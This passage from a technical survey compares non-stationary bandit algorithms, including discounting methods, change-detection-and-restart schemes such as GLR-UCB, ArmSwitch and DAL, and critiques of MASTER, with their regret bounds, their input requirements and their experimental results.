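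The regret is of order d^(2/3)Γ^(1/3)T^(2/3) for Γ sudden changes and d^(3/4)P^(1/4)T^(3/4) for gradual drift of path length P, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the reward function. In tests over 5,000 rounds with five features and 30 new options in every round, the method had lower regret than all the competing methods, both when θ turned through a full circle and when it reversed halfway. Lee and Oh set each discount factor to the value given by its theory, which depends on the true amount of change. In practice, a learner would have to guess that amount.

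### Detecting changes and restarting

The alternative is to run an ordinary bandit method with a change detector and restart after each alarm. The detector can only test rewards that the learner has collected, so most such methods force some exploration. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) sets two of them, M-UCB and CUSUM-UCB, to explore at random in a share √(MK log T / T) of rounds, where M is the number of changes, K the number of options and T the number of rounds. With three options, two changes and 10,000 rounds, that share is 7.4%. A third method, GLR-UCB, replaces M with the number of alarms so far, so it doesn't require the number of changes in advance.

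ArmSwitch, from *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022), also avoids this requirement. It rejects options that have proved inferior but schedules new tests of them at random. In each round, with probability ε√(s/(KT)), it schedules a test of about 1/ε² tries, which is enough to detect a lead of size ε. Here K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and s is the number of restarts plus one. If a rejected option now leads by ε, a long enough test takes about √(KT/s)/ε rounds to arrive, and each round of waiting adds ε to the loss. The expected loss before that test is therefore about √(KT/s) whatever the size of the lead, or about 316 for ten options, 10,000 rounds and s = 1. The total regret depends on how often a different option becomes best, not on changes among inferior options.

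Komiyama and colleagues combine ADWIN with UCB or Thompson sampling. They drop forced exploration by assuming that all options change together, as the readings in a factory might when the whole system enters a new state. The learner can then detect a change from whichever option it is using, and regret stays of order log T if nothing changes. The method has no such guarantee if only a neglected option improves.

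*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, DAL, that can add restarts to almost any bandit method. It combines an ordinary learner, a detector and a fixed set of options to probe at intervals. If the ordinary learner's regret is of order √T, DAL's is of order √((M + 1)T) for M changes, up to logarithmic factors and provided that probing doesn't add more regret than learning does. DAL requires T and a bound on the noise as inputs, but not the number, times or sizes of the changes.

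That guarantee requires changes to be detectable and far apart. With ten options to probe and 50,000 rounds, the prescribed schedule would repeat its probes only after about 165,000 rounds, and changes would have to be many times that far apart. The experiments also ran for 50,000 rounds but included many more changes than the guarantee allows. DAL still did better than its competitors, but in problems with a finite list of options the tested version also monitored the learner's ordinary choices, which probably accounts for most of its detections.

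| Method | How it adapts | What it must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted and sliding-window UCB | Steady forgetting | T and the number of changes, to set its memory |
| Lee and Oh | Steady forgetting | T and the amount of change, to set its memory |
| M-UCB, CUSUM-UCB | Restart after an alarm | T and the number of changes, to set its exploration |
| GLR-UCB | Restart after an alarm | T |
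| ArmSwitch | Random tests of rejected options, with restarts | T |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Adaptive window, no forced exploration | That all options change together |
| DAL | Restart after an alarm | T and a noise limit; large, well-separated changes for its guarantee |

MASTER, another general restart method, checks for violations of the regret bound that its learner should satisfy if nothing changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that its thresholds prevent it from detecting changes in runs of practical length, and that *DARLING* (2026) identified an error that invalidates MASTER's published proof. In Lee and Oh's tests, MASTER's regret grew almost linearly, though its guarantee was not meant to cover the setting they tested.

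The less often a learner probes its options, the longer it can take to notice a change. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which option to probe, using a detector that saw only the forced probes. One rule probed the options in a fixed order. The other also probed every option regularly, but directed about a third of its probes mainly to the options with the strongest evidence of change. Over 50,000 rounds, the second rule detected an average of 6.3 of 9.3 changes, compared with 5.1 for the fixed order, and its average delay for detected changes was 1,030 rounds instead of 1,624. The regret was nearly the same. Over a million rounds, the second rule cut the delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and the regret by 13%.

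They also compared DAL with WeightUCB, a discounted method, on a target that followed a random walk. WeightUCB received the true amount of variation in each run. With the smallest steps tested, its regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. As the steps grew, WeightUCB's regret fell below DAL's in two of the three types of problem and came within 3–4% of it in the other. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that a slowly drifting target looks almost stationary over the learner's recent observations, so discounting discards useful data. With fast drift, the estimates go out of date before the detector has enough data to trigger a restart.
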